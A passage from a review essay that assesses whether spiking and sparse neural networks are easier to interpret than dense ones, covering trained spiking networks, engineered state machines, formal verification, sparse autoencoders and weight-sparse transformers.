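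In *Task success in trained spiking neural network models*, Zhu, Smith and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent networks with surrogate gradients, without choosing any factors beforehand. Each network had 240 excitatory and 60 inhibitory units. It received signals from videos of drifting dots and had to report, every millisecond, whether all the dots or only 15% of them were moving in the same direction.

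After training, some units fired more for one kind of motion and some for the other. Inhibitory connections between units with opposite preferences were on average twice as strong as those between units with the same preference, though the two had been about equal before training. Excitatory connections between units with opposite preferences were 0.6 times as strong as those between units with the same preference. In this "push-pull" arrangement, each group mainly excites itself and inhibits the other.

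To test whether push-pull mattered, Zhu and colleagues trained more networks without connections among the excitatory units. Push-pull did not develop, and the average error rose from 0.28 to 0.33. Push-pull also failed to develop, and performance fell, when they let individual units both excite and inhibit others. But they made these changes before or during training, so they were comparing different networks. The results show that push-pull and good performance tend to occur together. To find out whether a finished network relies on push-pull, they would need to weaken the inhibition between the groups after training and predict the resulting errors.

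Researchers have done this kind of test on continuous-valued networks. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (2025) identified a group of "kick neurons" that seemed to push activity from one cluster of states to another. Silencing them stopped the switching, as did silencing the units that drove them with noise. Strengthening them made the activity overshoot. The same manipulations of unrelated units left the switching intact.

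*Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability* (2026) disturbed spiking and other recurrent networks after training. In 13 of 55 combinations of network and disturbance, both the network's behaviour and predictions based on its early internal activity got worse. Removing the memory in a spiking network's membrane potentials had one of the strongest effects. This shows that the network needs that memory, but it doesn't show what the network uses the memory for.

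### Do population summaries miss the timing of spikes?

Most of these explanations would apply equally well to a dense recurrent network. DePasquale and colleagues copied two of their sets of factors from continuous-valued networks, and Cimeša and colleagues took their predictions from one. Push-pull requires excitation and inhibition but may not require spikes. *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks* found a related mechanism in a continuous-valued network, where signals about the current context inhibit the irrelevant input. If anything, a spiking network takes more work to explain, because the analyst also has to show that the irregular spikes average out.

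These summaries smooth away precise spike timing, which may be where spiking networks do something different. Some trained networks depend on that timing. Zhu and colleagues randomly shifted each spike in their trained networks by up to 5 milliseconds, without changing the number of spikes. The average error rose from 0.28 to 0.4, more than halfway to the 0.50 of untrained networks. The researchers think single connections are too weak to drive the output unless several spikes arrive together.

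Yu and colleagues trained networks that could recognise some spoken words from spike timing alone. They also trained a network to tell two classes apart mainly by the gap between paired spikes, and it was about 95% accurate. When they moved more than half of the spikes to random times, accuracy fell to about 75%, the level achievable from firing rates alone. These networks had no recurrent connections, so the results show that training can exploit spike timing but not how a recurrent network would do so.

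DePasquale and colleagues answer part of this objection well. A factor sums the spikes of many units, so it can change faster than any one of them fires. A unit's underlying rate can rise and fall ten times a second even if the unit never exceeds five spikes per second. A network can therefore be sensitive to timing differences of a few milliseconds and still be described by population factors, as long as the analyst does not smooth the data too much. If several spikes arrive together, as Zhu and colleagues propose, they would appear as a brief peak in a factor computed at fine time resolution.

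The answer is weaker for networks in which units correct one another's errors. *Comparison of FORCE trained spiking and rate neural networks* describes designs with fast, strong connections, where changes in some units' spike times cancel changes in others'. A summary of the population's activity would leave out the corrections that keep it steady. DePasquale and colleagues accept that synchrony and oscillations may sometimes need a different kind of description.

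Tools for analysing individual spikes are still limited. *Causal pieces* (2025) divides a network's possible inputs into regions in which the same earlier spikes cause the output. Its results cover feedforward networks, and it notes that they have not yet been established for recurrent networks, surrogate-gradient training or most cases of repeated firing.

Random shifts like those of Zhu and colleagues cannot settle the dispute, because they blur the factors and scramble the individual spikes at the same time. A better test would exchange spikes between units while keeping every factor unchanged at every millisecond. If the network still performed well, the factors would be a sufficient description of what it computes; if it failed, which unit fired each spike would matter beyond what the factors capture.

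## Spiking networks designed or restricted so that they can be read

Analysts of trained recurrent networks have to discover which patterns of activity matter and what they mean. Engineers can avoid that work by deciding what the activity will mean before the network runs, or by restricting the weights enough that a computer can work out their consequences. The best evidence that spiking networks can be transparent comes from networks built in these ways.

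### One group of neurons for each state

Every digital spiking network is formally a state machine, but it usually has too many states to list. In a neural state machine, engineers choose a few meaningful states and build the network to stay in them.

A design from the Institute of Neuroinformatics in Zurich gives each state its own population of neurons. In *Robust State-Dependent Computation in Neuromorphic Electronic Systems*, Liang and Indiveri describe a neuromorphic-chip version with eight analog neurons per population. As in the fly's compass, the neurons in an active population keep each other firing, and shared inhibition allows only one population to be active at a time.

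The equations for the firing rate show why a population works like a switch. If it excites itself with strength *w* and has a threshold *T*, its rate without inhibition balances at *T* / (*w* − 1), which is 5 spikes per second when *w* = 2 and *T* = 5. Below that rate the activity dies out, and above it the activity grows until inhibition stops it, for example at 25 spikes per second. Small disturbances therefore don't switch the population on or off.

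Each transition has its own population of neurons. Suppose a coin should unlock a locked turnstile. Inhibition normally keeps the transition population silent, but the "locked" population lifts that inhibition. A coin can therefore activate the transition population only while the turnstile is locked, and the transition population then helps the "unlocked" population win the competition.

Liang and Indiveri tested a machine with 8 states, 16 inputs and 128 transitions. They triggered 10,000 transitions in random order, and all succeeded. An earlier design succeeded in 89% to 97% of cases, depending on the kind of transition.

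Anyone who knows which neurons belong to which state can read such a machine from a plot of its spikes. *It Is Simple to Program with Spiking Neurons* (2025) extends this to a simulated agent that obeys typed commands and answers questions. The agent has 2,034 neurons and is built mostly from groups of ten. When a user asks where the apple is, two short stripes appear on the plot, one from the group for the apple and one from the group for room 2, and the agent answers that the apple is in room 2.

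The programmers can read these stripes because they assigned the groups their meanings. For instance, neurons 1834 to 1843 represent the starting state of the agent's map. Someone who didn't know the assignments would see only that some neighbouring neurons kept firing for more than a second.

### States stored as random patterns

Giving every state its own neurons limits the number of states. *Distributed Representations Enable Robust Multi-Timescale Symbolic Computation in Neuromorphic Hardware* (Cotteret, Greatorex and colleagues, 2025) describes a network whose states share neurons instead. The network consists of blocks in which only one neuron can fire at a time. Each state is a set of neurons, one chosen at random from every block.

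A simplified network for a light might have four blocks of three neurons:

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron that fires in "off" | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Neuron that fires in "on" | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of the "switch on" input | none | none | silences the block | silences the block |

One set of connections keeps the network in its current state. Every neuron in a pattern sends a signal of 1 to all the neurons in that pattern, including itself. While the light is off, each "off" neuron receives a total input of at least 4. The neurons that belong only to "on" receive 1, from neuron 3 in block 2, which belongs to both patterns. In each block the neuron with the most input wins, so the light stays off.

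A second set of connections makes the switch possible. The "off" neurons in blocks 1 and 2 each send +1 to the "on" pattern and −1 to the "off" pattern. Those in blocks 3 and 4 do the reverse, so the effects cancel while all four neurons fire. When the "switch on" input silences blocks 3 and 4, the effects of blocks 1 and 2 remain. A neuron that belongs only to "on" now receives 1 + 2 = 3, and one that belongs only to "off" receives 2 − 2 = 0. Blocks 1 and 2 therefore change to the "on" pattern, and the other blocks follow when the input ends.

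The full design adds a "bridge" pattern for each state. The network stays in the bridge pattern while an input lasts and moves to the new state when the input stops, so one long input can't cause two transitions.

Cotteret and colleagues used this method to build a machine that divides by 23. It reads a binary number one digit at a time, and each of its 23 states represents a possible remainder so far. For each new digit, the machine doubles the remainder, adds 1 if the digit is 1, and subtracts 23 if the result is 23 or more. For 68, which is 1000100 in binary, the states are 1, 2, 4, 8, 17, 11 and 22. The machine gave the right answer for every sequence the researchers tried, both in simulation and on Intel's neuromorphic chip Loihi 2.

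The simulated machine has 2,048 neurons in 256 blocks of eight. Someone with the codebook, the list of patterns, can identify the state by counting how many blocks match each pattern. The right pattern matches the activity in nearly every block, while any other matches in about 32 by chance.

An observer who sees only the spikes cannot name the state. Each neuron belongs to the patterns of about three of the 23 states, so nearly every neuron is polysemantic by design. With a long enough recording, the observer could identify the recurring patterns and work out which inputs lead from one to another, but would still have to recognise the resulting diagram as division by 23.

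The overlap that makes single neurons hard to read also lets the network hold more states. If each state needed 256 neurons of its own, the network could hold only eight. With overlapping patterns, the number of possible states grows almost with the square of the number of neurons. The machine also kept working in simulation after the researchers reduced every weight to 0 or 1 and added heavy noise, because no single neuron or connection matters much.

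### Weights that record what occurs together

People wrote the rules for these state machines. *Native Explainability for Bayesian Confidence Propagation Neural Networks* (Makridis, Fatouros and colleagues, 2026) makes a bolder claim about a network that learns, calling it "an inherently transparent model" because each weight has a fixed statistical meaning.

A Bayesian confidence propagation network learns by tracking how often its units are active, separately and together. The weight between units *i* and *j* is

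w_ij = log(p_ij / (p_i p_j))

where p_i and p_j are the probabilities that each unit is active, and p_ij is the probability that both are. Suppose 25% of the fruit in a collection is yellow, 20% are bananas, and 15% are yellow bananas. If colour and type were unrelated, only 0.25 × 0.20 = 5% would be yellow bananas. The actual share is three times as high, so the weight from "yellow" to "banana" is log 3, or 1.10. A share of 5% would give a weight of 0, and a share of 1% would give −1.61.

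Each unit also has a bias, log p_j, which reflects how common the unit's category is. The network adds the weights of the active inputs to the bias. For a yellow fruit, the total for "banana" is log 0.2 + log 3 = log 0.6, which is correct because 60% of the yellow fruit are bananas.

These weights are easier to interpret than those of an ordinary network, but someone who reads every weight correctly can still misread the output. For example, if the network receives the colour from two cameras that always agree, it counts the same evidence twice. The value for "banana" becomes 0.2 × 3 × 3 = 1.8. The value for "not banana", which has a probability of 0.8 and a factor of 0.5 for yellow, becomes 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2. After rescaling the two values to add up to 1, the network gives a 90% probability that the fruit is a banana, although the true probability is still 60%.

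Makridis and colleagues say that the network's outputs are calibrated by construction, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. The example shows that this depends on the inputs being independent of each other once the answer is known, and in real data they often are not.

The paper lists sixteen kinds of explanation that could be calculated from a trained network, but it tests none of them. Its example, a financial risk assessment, uses made-up values. The paper doesn't measure whether the explanations are faithful to the network or whether they help people, and leaves both for future work.

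The network organises its units into groups called hypercolumns, each meant to represent one attribute, such as colour. The input groups have clear meanings because people decide what data they receive. The meanings of the hidden groups are less clear, so Makridis and colleagues propose naming them before training. A financial network might have five hidden groups, named volatility, volume, momentum, spread and sentiment.

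However, the hidden units learn without labels, and the learning rule doesn't use the groups' names, so swapping the names "volume" and "sentiment" would not change the trained network. A designer could make a name more likely to fit by connecting the "volatility" group only to data on volatility, but the network can change its connections as it learns.

Makridis and colleagues suggest two checks after training. One measures whether the units in a group have learned different weights, and the other compares the inputs the network relies on with an expert's ranking. These checks could reveal a badly chosen design, but they can't show that a hidden group represents volatility. That would require evidence that the group's activity follows volatility in new data, and that changing the activity affects decisions as a change in volatility would.

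None of this depends on spikes, because the network also has a continuous version, and the spiking version learns the same weights as the continuous one on average.

### Turning a spiking unit into a formula

Kar and colleagues restrict a spiking network so that they can write it as logic. Every weight is 0 or 1 in one version, and −1, 0 or 1 in a second. The units do not leak, and their potential returns to zero after each spike.

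Consider a unit with three inputs, *a*, *b* and *c*, each with a weight of 1. It fires when its potential reaches 2. If it starts empty, it fires when

(*a* and *b*) or (*a* and *c*) or (*b* and *c*)

If it has already stored one spike, it fires when

*a* or *b* or *c*

No other case is possible, because a unit that had stored two spikes would have fired and reset. Kar and colleagues write such formulas for every unit at every time step, which gives an exact logical description of the network.

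They use this description to find what logicians call an abductive explanation, which is a set of input values that guarantees the output whatever the other inputs are, and that stops guaranteeing it if any one value is removed. Suppose the unit starts empty and all three inputs are on. Then "*a* and *b* are on" explains the spike, because the unit would fire with or without *c*, and neither *a* nor *b* alone would be enough. "*b* and *c* are on" explains it equally well, so a spike can have more than one explanation. If only *c* is on, the unit stays silent, and the explanation is that *a* and *b* are off.

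To explain how a network classified a handwritten digit, the method starts with all 784 pixels and goes through them one at a time. It drops a pixel if a solver finds that the other remaining pixels still guarantee the output.

Kar and colleagues tried two ways of encoding the network. The first uses pure logic, as in the formulas above, and handles the combinations of inputs that make a unit fire. There can be a huge number of these. A unit that needs 50 of its 100 inputs has about 10²⁹ such combinations. The second encoding allows arithmetic, so the first formula above becomes simply *a* + *b* + *c* ≥ 2. It was far faster:

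| Digits | Hidden units | Time per explanation, pure logic | Time per explanation, with arithmetic | Average pixels in explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5 and 9 | 8 | 11.1 hours | 192 seconds | 98 |
| 1, 5 and 9 | 16 | 5.8 hours | 483 seconds | 214 |
| 1, 5 and 9 | 32 | 10.7 hours | 491 seconds | 164 |
| All ten | 32 | not reported | 1.0 hour | 280 |
| All ten | 64 | not reported | 47 minutes | 432 |
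| All ten | 128 | not reported | 16 minutes | 437 |

Kar and colleagues say that the method scales well because its running time grows linearly with the number of inputs, but this counts only the number of calls to the solver. Each call can take exponentially long in the worst case, so the method may still be impractical for larger networks. Larger networks did not always take longer, however. Of the ten-digit networks in the table, the one with the most hidden units was the quickest to explain.

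An abductive explanation gives a much stronger guarantee than a heatmap. If the explanation contains 98 pixels, the other 686 can change in any way without affecting the output. This is a precise prediction about an intervention, one of the four tests of understanding.

The explanations do less well on the other tests. They don't show what any hidden unit does, and a list of 437 pixels covers more than half the image. The lists are probably long because the guarantee must hold for every setting of the remaining pixels, including settings that look nothing like a digit. Each explanation also covers the output at only one time step, using the pixels at that step, so it doesn't describe how earlier spikes built up the potentials.

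### Pixels that cannot matter

Kar and colleagues compared their method with SHAP, the scoring method that Jung used. Because many weights are zero, some pixels have no connection to the hidden layer and can't affect the answer. An abductive explanation never includes these pixels, but on average they made up 47% of the pixels that SHAP marked as relevant.

SHAP estimates its scores from samples, and its errors fell as the number of samples rose:

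| Samples | Computing time | Pixels wrongly marked as relevant |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.7 seconds | 57% |
| 100,000 | 38.3 seconds | 46% |
| 1,000,000 | 173.6 seconds | 37% |

Kar and colleagues attribute the errors to the fact that SHAP doesn't use the network's internal structure. That is reasonable, but sampling noise may cause much of the problem, because the exact score of a disconnected pixel is zero in the standard calculation, which varies pixels independently. An analyst with access to the weights could also remove the disconnected pixels before running SHAP. The comparison is therefore good evidence against trusting SHAP scores from small samples, but it doesn't show that spiking networks are easier to explain.

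Researchers had already found abductive explanations for networks without spikes. Kar and colleagues cite one study that converted binary networks into decision diagrams and another that handled a network with real-valued weights on a three-digit task. Finding explanations for spiking networks is harder in one respect, because the solver has to consider every unit at every time step.

### Proving what a spiking network will do

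An abductive explanation is a small example of formal verification, the kind of proof that Hadad and colleagues used on image classifiers. Engineers want such proofs for spiking networks that might control vehicles or medical devices.

Early work focused on single neurons and very small circuits. In *Model based verification of spiking neural networks in cyber physical systems*, Pradhan, King and colleagues (2023) translated spiking neurons into state machines with clocks. They verified all 20 firing behaviours of Izhikevich's neuron model, then applied the method to two controllers, one of which makes a car follow another.

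The most thorough approach examines every state a network can reach. Zandian Jazi, De Maria and Leturc (2026), in *A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks*, did this for neurons that fire with a probability that depends on their potential. In the most detailed model, a single neuron had 18 reachable states, and chains of two, three and four neurons had 246, 13,180 and 362,289. A diamond-shaped network of five neurons exceeded the two gigabytes of memory available. The researchers estimate this approach can handle about four neurons in the most detailed model and somewhat more than ten in the simplest one.

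Rounding the weights can reduce the number of states. In a model with whole-number weights from −3 to 3, the chain of four neurons had only 88 states. But rounding can change what a neuron does. Suppose the original weights run from −100 to 100, and a neuron with a threshold of 80 receives a spike through a weight of 80. The neuron should be able to fire. Scaling by 3/100 turns both numbers into 2.4. The method then rounds the weight to the nearest whole number, 2, but rounds the threshold up to 3, so the neuron stays silent. Rounding can also make a neuron fire when it shouldn't. Zandian Jazi and colleagues proved that a single step can go wrong only when the input is close to the threshold. Even so, a property proved for the rounded network may not hold for the original.

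Solvers can handle larger networks because they don't have to list every state. *SMT-Based Modeling and Verification of Spiking Neural Networks* used one to check whether small input changes could alter a classifier's answer on flower measurements and handwritten digits. Seong, Kim and Ko (2024), in *Towards Efficient Formal Verification of Spiking Neural Network*, found that approach too slow for practical use even on small networks. They reduced the work by using a time-to-first-spike code, in which each input neuron spikes only once.

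The choice of input code greatly changes the number of cases a proof must cover. For a 784-pixel image and a network that runs for ten time steps, a rate code allows a spike to be present or absent at each of 7,840 positions, so there are about 31 million ways to change at most two of them. With one spike per pixel, there are at most about 1.2 million ways to shift the spikes by a total of two steps or less. Seong and colleagues report that their method can verify networks at scales that were previously unmanageable.

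Even so, they consider spiking networks harder to verify and to interpret analytically than conventional ones, because the input extends over time and the all-or-none output is not differentiable. Some people expect these same properties to make spiking networks transparent.

*Scalable verification of quantized neural networks* shows that verifying networks with rounded numbers is, in the worst case, probably harder than verifying networks with exact real numbers. Kar and colleagues benefited from simple weights partly because their networks were small. The largest had 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 units and 10 outputs, but this is still far more than the handful of neurons that Zandian Jazi and colleagues could check exhaustively.

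Gupta, Ghosh and colleagues trained dense controllers, converted them into spiking ones and adjusted how long the spiking controllers run so that their outputs stay within a safe range (*Configuring Safe Spiking Neural Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems through Formal Verification*). They demonstrated this on five benchmark controllers.

### What the restrictions cost

Known codes, small size and restricted weights make these networks readable, and networks without spikes can have all three. Some of Kar and colleagues' networks run for only one time step. Their units start empty and cannot accumulate input over time, so they behave exactly like ordinary threshold units.

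The restrictions reduce accuracy. Kar and colleagues' networks correctly classified 92% to 95% of test images when distinguishing three digits, and 85% to 92% with all ten. Small dense networks with unrestricted weights usually exceed 97% on the ten-digit task. Kar and colleagues accept this trade-off, and note that a binary network needs considerably more units than an ordinary one to reach acceptable accuracy.

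Time steps involve a similar trade-off. With 128 hidden units, a four-step network scored 92% and a single-step network scored 87%. Part of the difference may come from the input code, since the single-step network received each pixel only as on or off. But every extra step adds formulas for the solver to process. Networks that use precise spike timing need more steps to become accurate, so Kar and colleagues made theirs easier to explain partly by deciding against timing codes.

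The engineered state machines made no errors in their tests, but their designers had to know the algorithm before building them. Nobody can write out the states and transitions for recognising a leopard in a photograph, so engineers train networks for such tasks.

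## How spiking and sparse networks compare with dense ones

Most studies of trained spiking networks include no dense network for comparison. They can show that analysts understood something about a spiking network, but not that a dense network doing the same job would have been harder to understand.

### The experiment that would answer the question

A fair test would compare a spiking network with a dense one trained on the same data, with the same layers and number of weights. The two should also be about equally accurate, since a network that fails on the hard cases may be easier to explain only because it does less. Analysts would study both networks with the same tools for the same length of time, and researchers would score the analysts' explanations on new inputs.

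*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve another practical goal. One way to score the explanations under this definition would be to have analysts use them to predict how each of 100 ablations would change a network's answers, then count the correct predictions.

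The test would also have to separate the effects of spikes, sparse activity and sparse connections. Varying all three independently would require eight kinds of network, each trained several times.

It can be hard to use the same tools on spiking and dense networks, because gradient methods suit dense networks and methods based on the gaps between spikes don't apply to them. Ablation works on both. So does measuring correlations between units in consecutive layers, the approach used in *Rare Events, Real Signals*, a paper about spiking networks.

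Researchers already have reasonable ways to score explanations. Nguyen and colleagues judged theirs on correctness, completeness, size, and sensitivity to changes in the input, but they did this only for spiking networks. Not everyone expects spiking networks to be easier to interpret than dense ones. *A Novel Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection Approach for Spiking Neural Networks* (2022) describes spiking networks as "inherently opaque", like traditional networks.

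### Do spiking and dense networks learn the same things?

The best-matched pairs of networks are in *Uncovering the Representation of Spiking Neural Networks Trained with Surrogate Gradient*, for which Li, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained spiking and dense versions of ResNets. These are image classifiers with shortcuts that add the input of each block of layers to its output. With 20 layers, the dense network classified 91.1% of small photographs correctly and the spiking one 89.7%. When they made every layer 16 times as wide, both networks reached about 94.7%.

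The study compared layers using centred kernel alignment. This measure records how similar a layer's activity is for every pair of images, then compares those similarities with another layer's. A score of 1 means both layers treat the same images as alike, and a score near 0 means their patterns of similarity are unrelated.

Most layers of the 20-layer spiking network had a similarity score above 0.5 with the matching dense layer, and some came close to 1. In a version eight times as wide, most layers scored above 0.8. Similarity was much lower in networks with 164 layers, but in deep networks it rose again wherever a shortcut rejoined the main path.

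Running the spiking networks for more time steps, up to 128, did not make them noticeably less similar to the dense ones. Their early layers did almost the same thing at every step, and cutting those layers to a single step lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. In these networks, at least, the time dimension seems to have added little that an analyst would not have found by studying the dense network.

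The result may not hold for other inputs. These networks received the same still image at every time step, so timing was of little use to them. On one dataset of event-camera recordings, the similarity fell from 0.9 in early layers to 0.5 in late ones. But the spiking network received each recording as ten frames and the dense network received it as one, so this difference may explain part of the drop.

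We also can't use these scores to determine which network is easier to interpret. Rotating a layer's activity can make every unit polysemantic, as in the earlier two-unit example, but it doesn't change how similar the activity is for any pair of images. The original and rotated layers would therefore score 1 when compared with each other, even though an analyst looking at single units would find the original much easier to read.

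High similarity makes interpretability less likely to differ greatly when analysts study whole layers rather than single units. *Benchmarking Spiking Neural Network Learning Methods with Varying Locality* (2024) uses the same measure but compares spiking networks only with one another.

### What analysts can do with dense networks

A fair comparison also has to include the tools researchers have built for interpreting dense networks. The best known is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates a layer's activity as a sum of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. Suppose two units have activity (3, 4.2), and the dictionary contains the direction (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can represent the activity as 5 times that feature, or (3, 4), which leaves (0, 0.2) unexplained. Because the dictionary can hold more features than the layer has units, the method can separate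 features stored in superposition.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2024 researchers could extract features from models with billions of parameters. Neuronpedia, a website that publishes such features, lists one from the dense language model Llama-3-8B under the label "references to the Euro currency and its implications". It is one of 65,536 features that an autoencoder found at a single layer. Another language model wrote the label, so the label is an untested hypothesis about the feature.

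Attribution graphs show how features influence one another. Researchers replace parts of a model with a more readable substitute, often a set of "transcoders", then draw arrows showing how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a graph might show a "Dallas" feature activating a "Texas" feature, which then helps produce "Austin".

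These tools have serious weaknesses. Hu and colleagues point out that an autoencoder's features are just one possible way to divide up a model's activity. Retraining the autoencoder can produce different individual features, although together they tend to cover the same parts of the activity. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. They also list known failures of the method, including the activity it leaves unexplained and the errors that build up when analysts replace parts of a model.

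An attribution graph can also match a model's output while misrepresenting the steps that produced it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small logical model whose workings the researchers knew. The transcoders represented a chain of several steps as a sum of one-step routes. In the Dallas example, this would be like drawing one arrow from "Dallas" to "Texas" and another straight from "Dallas" to "Austin". The graph would predict that the model could still answer "Austin" with "Texas" silenced, but the real model might fail.

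Interpreting a dense network may not always require a learned dictionary of features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that the neurons in a transformer's multilayer perceptrons, the layers that process each word separately, describe its computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do. They used those neurons to trace circuits. This makes dense networks easier to compare with spiking ones, because analysts could study the original neurons in both.

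### Sparse wiring without spikes

The best evidence that an architectural change can make a trained network easier to interpret comes from non-spiking transformers. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. They started with dense matrices and gradually reduced the number of weights kept, down to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models.

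They then measured how large a circuit each model needed for 20 simple tasks. In one task, the model had to close a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they replaced as many units as possible with their average activity while keeping the model's error below a fixed limit. They used a surrogate gradient, which is also used to train spiking networks, to learn which units to keep. The size of a circuit was the number of non-zero weights between the remaining units.

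The circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted text equally well. The sparse model could still do each task when the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with average values, but it did badly when they removed only the circuit.

Some circuits were small enough to explain completely. The one that matches a closing quotation mark to its opening mark has nine connections. An early unit detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Near the end of the text, an attention head uses the first unit's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's signal, which determines the closing mark.

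Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. From this explanation, the researchers predicted that the model would fail on long lists, because more text lowers the average. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 pieces of text, but only 0.04 among 50. The full model did fail on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

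Models with sparse weights need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. At a fixed size, making a model sparser simplifies its circuits but worsens its predictions. A larger model improves the trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had not managed to exceed tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They do not expect the method to produce models that compete with the best dense ones.

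Even the sparse models have some polysemantic units, and some of their features, such as the bracket average, carry information in their strength. A spiking network would have to spread such a value over time or across several units, which could make the value harder to read.

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) replicated the main results but presented evidence that the extracted circuits may not match the models' true computations. A small circuit can reproduce a model's answers on a narrow task without being the mechanism the model normally uses.

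The result is also about connections rather than activity. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* explains that zeroing weights is a straightforward way to guarantee that few parts of a model interact. Sparse activity in a spiking network doesn't guarantee this, but the two kinds of sparsity can occur together. When Gao and colleagues made their models' weights sparser, the activity passed between layers also became sparser. They separately limited activity inside the layers to one value in four.

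Having fewer connections does not always make a network easier to interpret. Pruning image classifiers has produced circuits with about 2.5 times fewer connections, but the units were no more selective and the features no easier to interpret.

### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, came closer to the fair test by scoring sparse and dense transformers with the same method. They set each non-zero weight in their sample to zero separately and found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".

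To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, and then did the reverse. Suppose removing a weight completely raises the model's error from 2.000 to 2.010. Restoring it only where the rule applies brings the error down to 2.001, so the rule accounts for 90% of the weight's effect. Restoring it only where the rule does not apply brings the error down to 2.009, so 10% of the effect lies elsewhere. A rule passes if the first figure is at least 75% and the second is at most 25%, so this one passes. Rules that apply to more than half of the text fail automatically, because otherwise a rule that always applied would get a perfect score.

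The researchers chose each rule on one sample of text and tested it on others. The strictest test required a reliably high average over ten new samples:

| Model | Passed on one new sample | Passed the strictest test |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

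The two models from Drori are the most useful comparison because they have the same architecture and were trained on the same collection of simple stories. About 98% of the sparse model's weights are zero. If each model had 100,000 weights, the sparse one would have about 2,000 nonzero weights, and the test would explain 192 of them and leave 1,808 unexplained. In the dense model, the test would explain more weights, 1,500, but leave far more unexplained, 98,500.

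Most non-zero weights failed in every model. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes, and most just check for a particular word or symbol. Changing the language model that wrote the rules changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points but did not change the order of the four models.

The method needs only ablations and predictions, so it should work on a spiking language model too. Researchers could apply it to a spiking and a dense transformer trained on the same text, and then to sparse versions of both.

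### Dragon Hatchling and its currency synapse

Sparse activity is one of the main selling points of Dragon Hatchling, a brain-inspired language model from the company Pathway. In *The Dragon Hatchling*, Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025) say the model offers "inherent interpretability" and performs about as well as transformers based on GPT-2 with the same number of parameters, from 10 million to one billion.

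The activity of the model's units is never negative, and few units are active at once. In one test with 65,536 units per layer, 4% to 7.5% of the units in one layer were active while the model memorised a random word. The share fell to about 2.5% when the word repeated.

The model's memory of a text consists of temporary changes in the strength of its connections, which Kosowski and colleagues call synapses. When unit *i* in one layer is active and unit *j* in the next layer then becomes active, the connection between them strengthens by the product of their activities. If *i* has activity 2 and *j* has activity 0.5, the connection strengthens by 1. If either unit is inactive, the connection does not strengthen. With 5% of the units active in each layer, only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the connections would change at each step, so an analyst could see which ones changed in response to a particular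 word.

Kosowski and colleagues describe these units as spiking neurons, but the version they trained passes continuous values through matrix operations, much as a ReLU network does. With 65,536 units, the full table of synapses would have about 4.3 billion entries for each layer, so the model stores a compressed version with 16.8 million. The researchers reconstruct the synapses from the activity when they want to study them.

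To find synapses with a clear meaning, researchers searched a translation model trained on European Parliament transcripts for connections whose strength separated sentences about a concept from other sentences. They present two examples, a "currency synapse" and a "country synapse". The currency synapse responds to both "British Pound" and the French "livre sterling", which suggests it tracks the concept rather than particular words.

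The currency synapse was tested on 50 sentences about European currencies and 50 about European politics that did not mention currencies, all written by ChatGPT. Of the 2,500 possible pairs of one currency sentence and one politics sentence, the synapse was stronger for the currency sentence in about 95%, far more than chance would explain.

This is good evidence that one synapse can distinguish currencies from politics, but weak evidence that the synapse has a single meaning, because it might also respond to prices, banks or numbers, which a test against politics could miss. It also doesn't show what the model uses the synapse for, which would require changing the synapse and predicting the effect on a translation. And we can't infer much about the billions of other synapses from one or two chosen by a search.

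Like Dragon Hatchling, the dense model Llama-3-8B has a readable representation of currency, a feature for the euro. Researchers had to train an autoencoder to find that feature, whereas the currency synapse is part of Dragon Hatchling's own memory. This could be an advantage for Dragon Hatchling if most of its synapses were as clear as the currency synapse, but nobody has shown that they are.

In August 2026, Pathway's *What emerges in trained BDH models* still relied on the same currency test and described it as proof of interpretability. No one outside Pathway seems to have repeated the test. Codesota, a website that covers AI research, describes a 25-million-parameter Dragon Hatchling released by a group called SlayerLab, but reports no test of its synapses.

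A much fairer comparison would take relatively little work, because Kosowski and colleagues already trained transformers of equal size on the same data to compare performance. They could search those transformers for units that separate currency sentences from others, apply the same test, and count how many concepts have a clear unit or synapse in each model. This would show whether Dragon Hatchling is easier to interpret, though any advantage might come from its sparse activity or its form of memory rather than from spikes.

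### Spiking language models

Other language models use spikes, but much of their design usually comes from dense models. Zhao and colleagues' models use a transformer's architecture, and an exact conversion of a dense model into a spiking one would also keep the dense model's polysemantic units.

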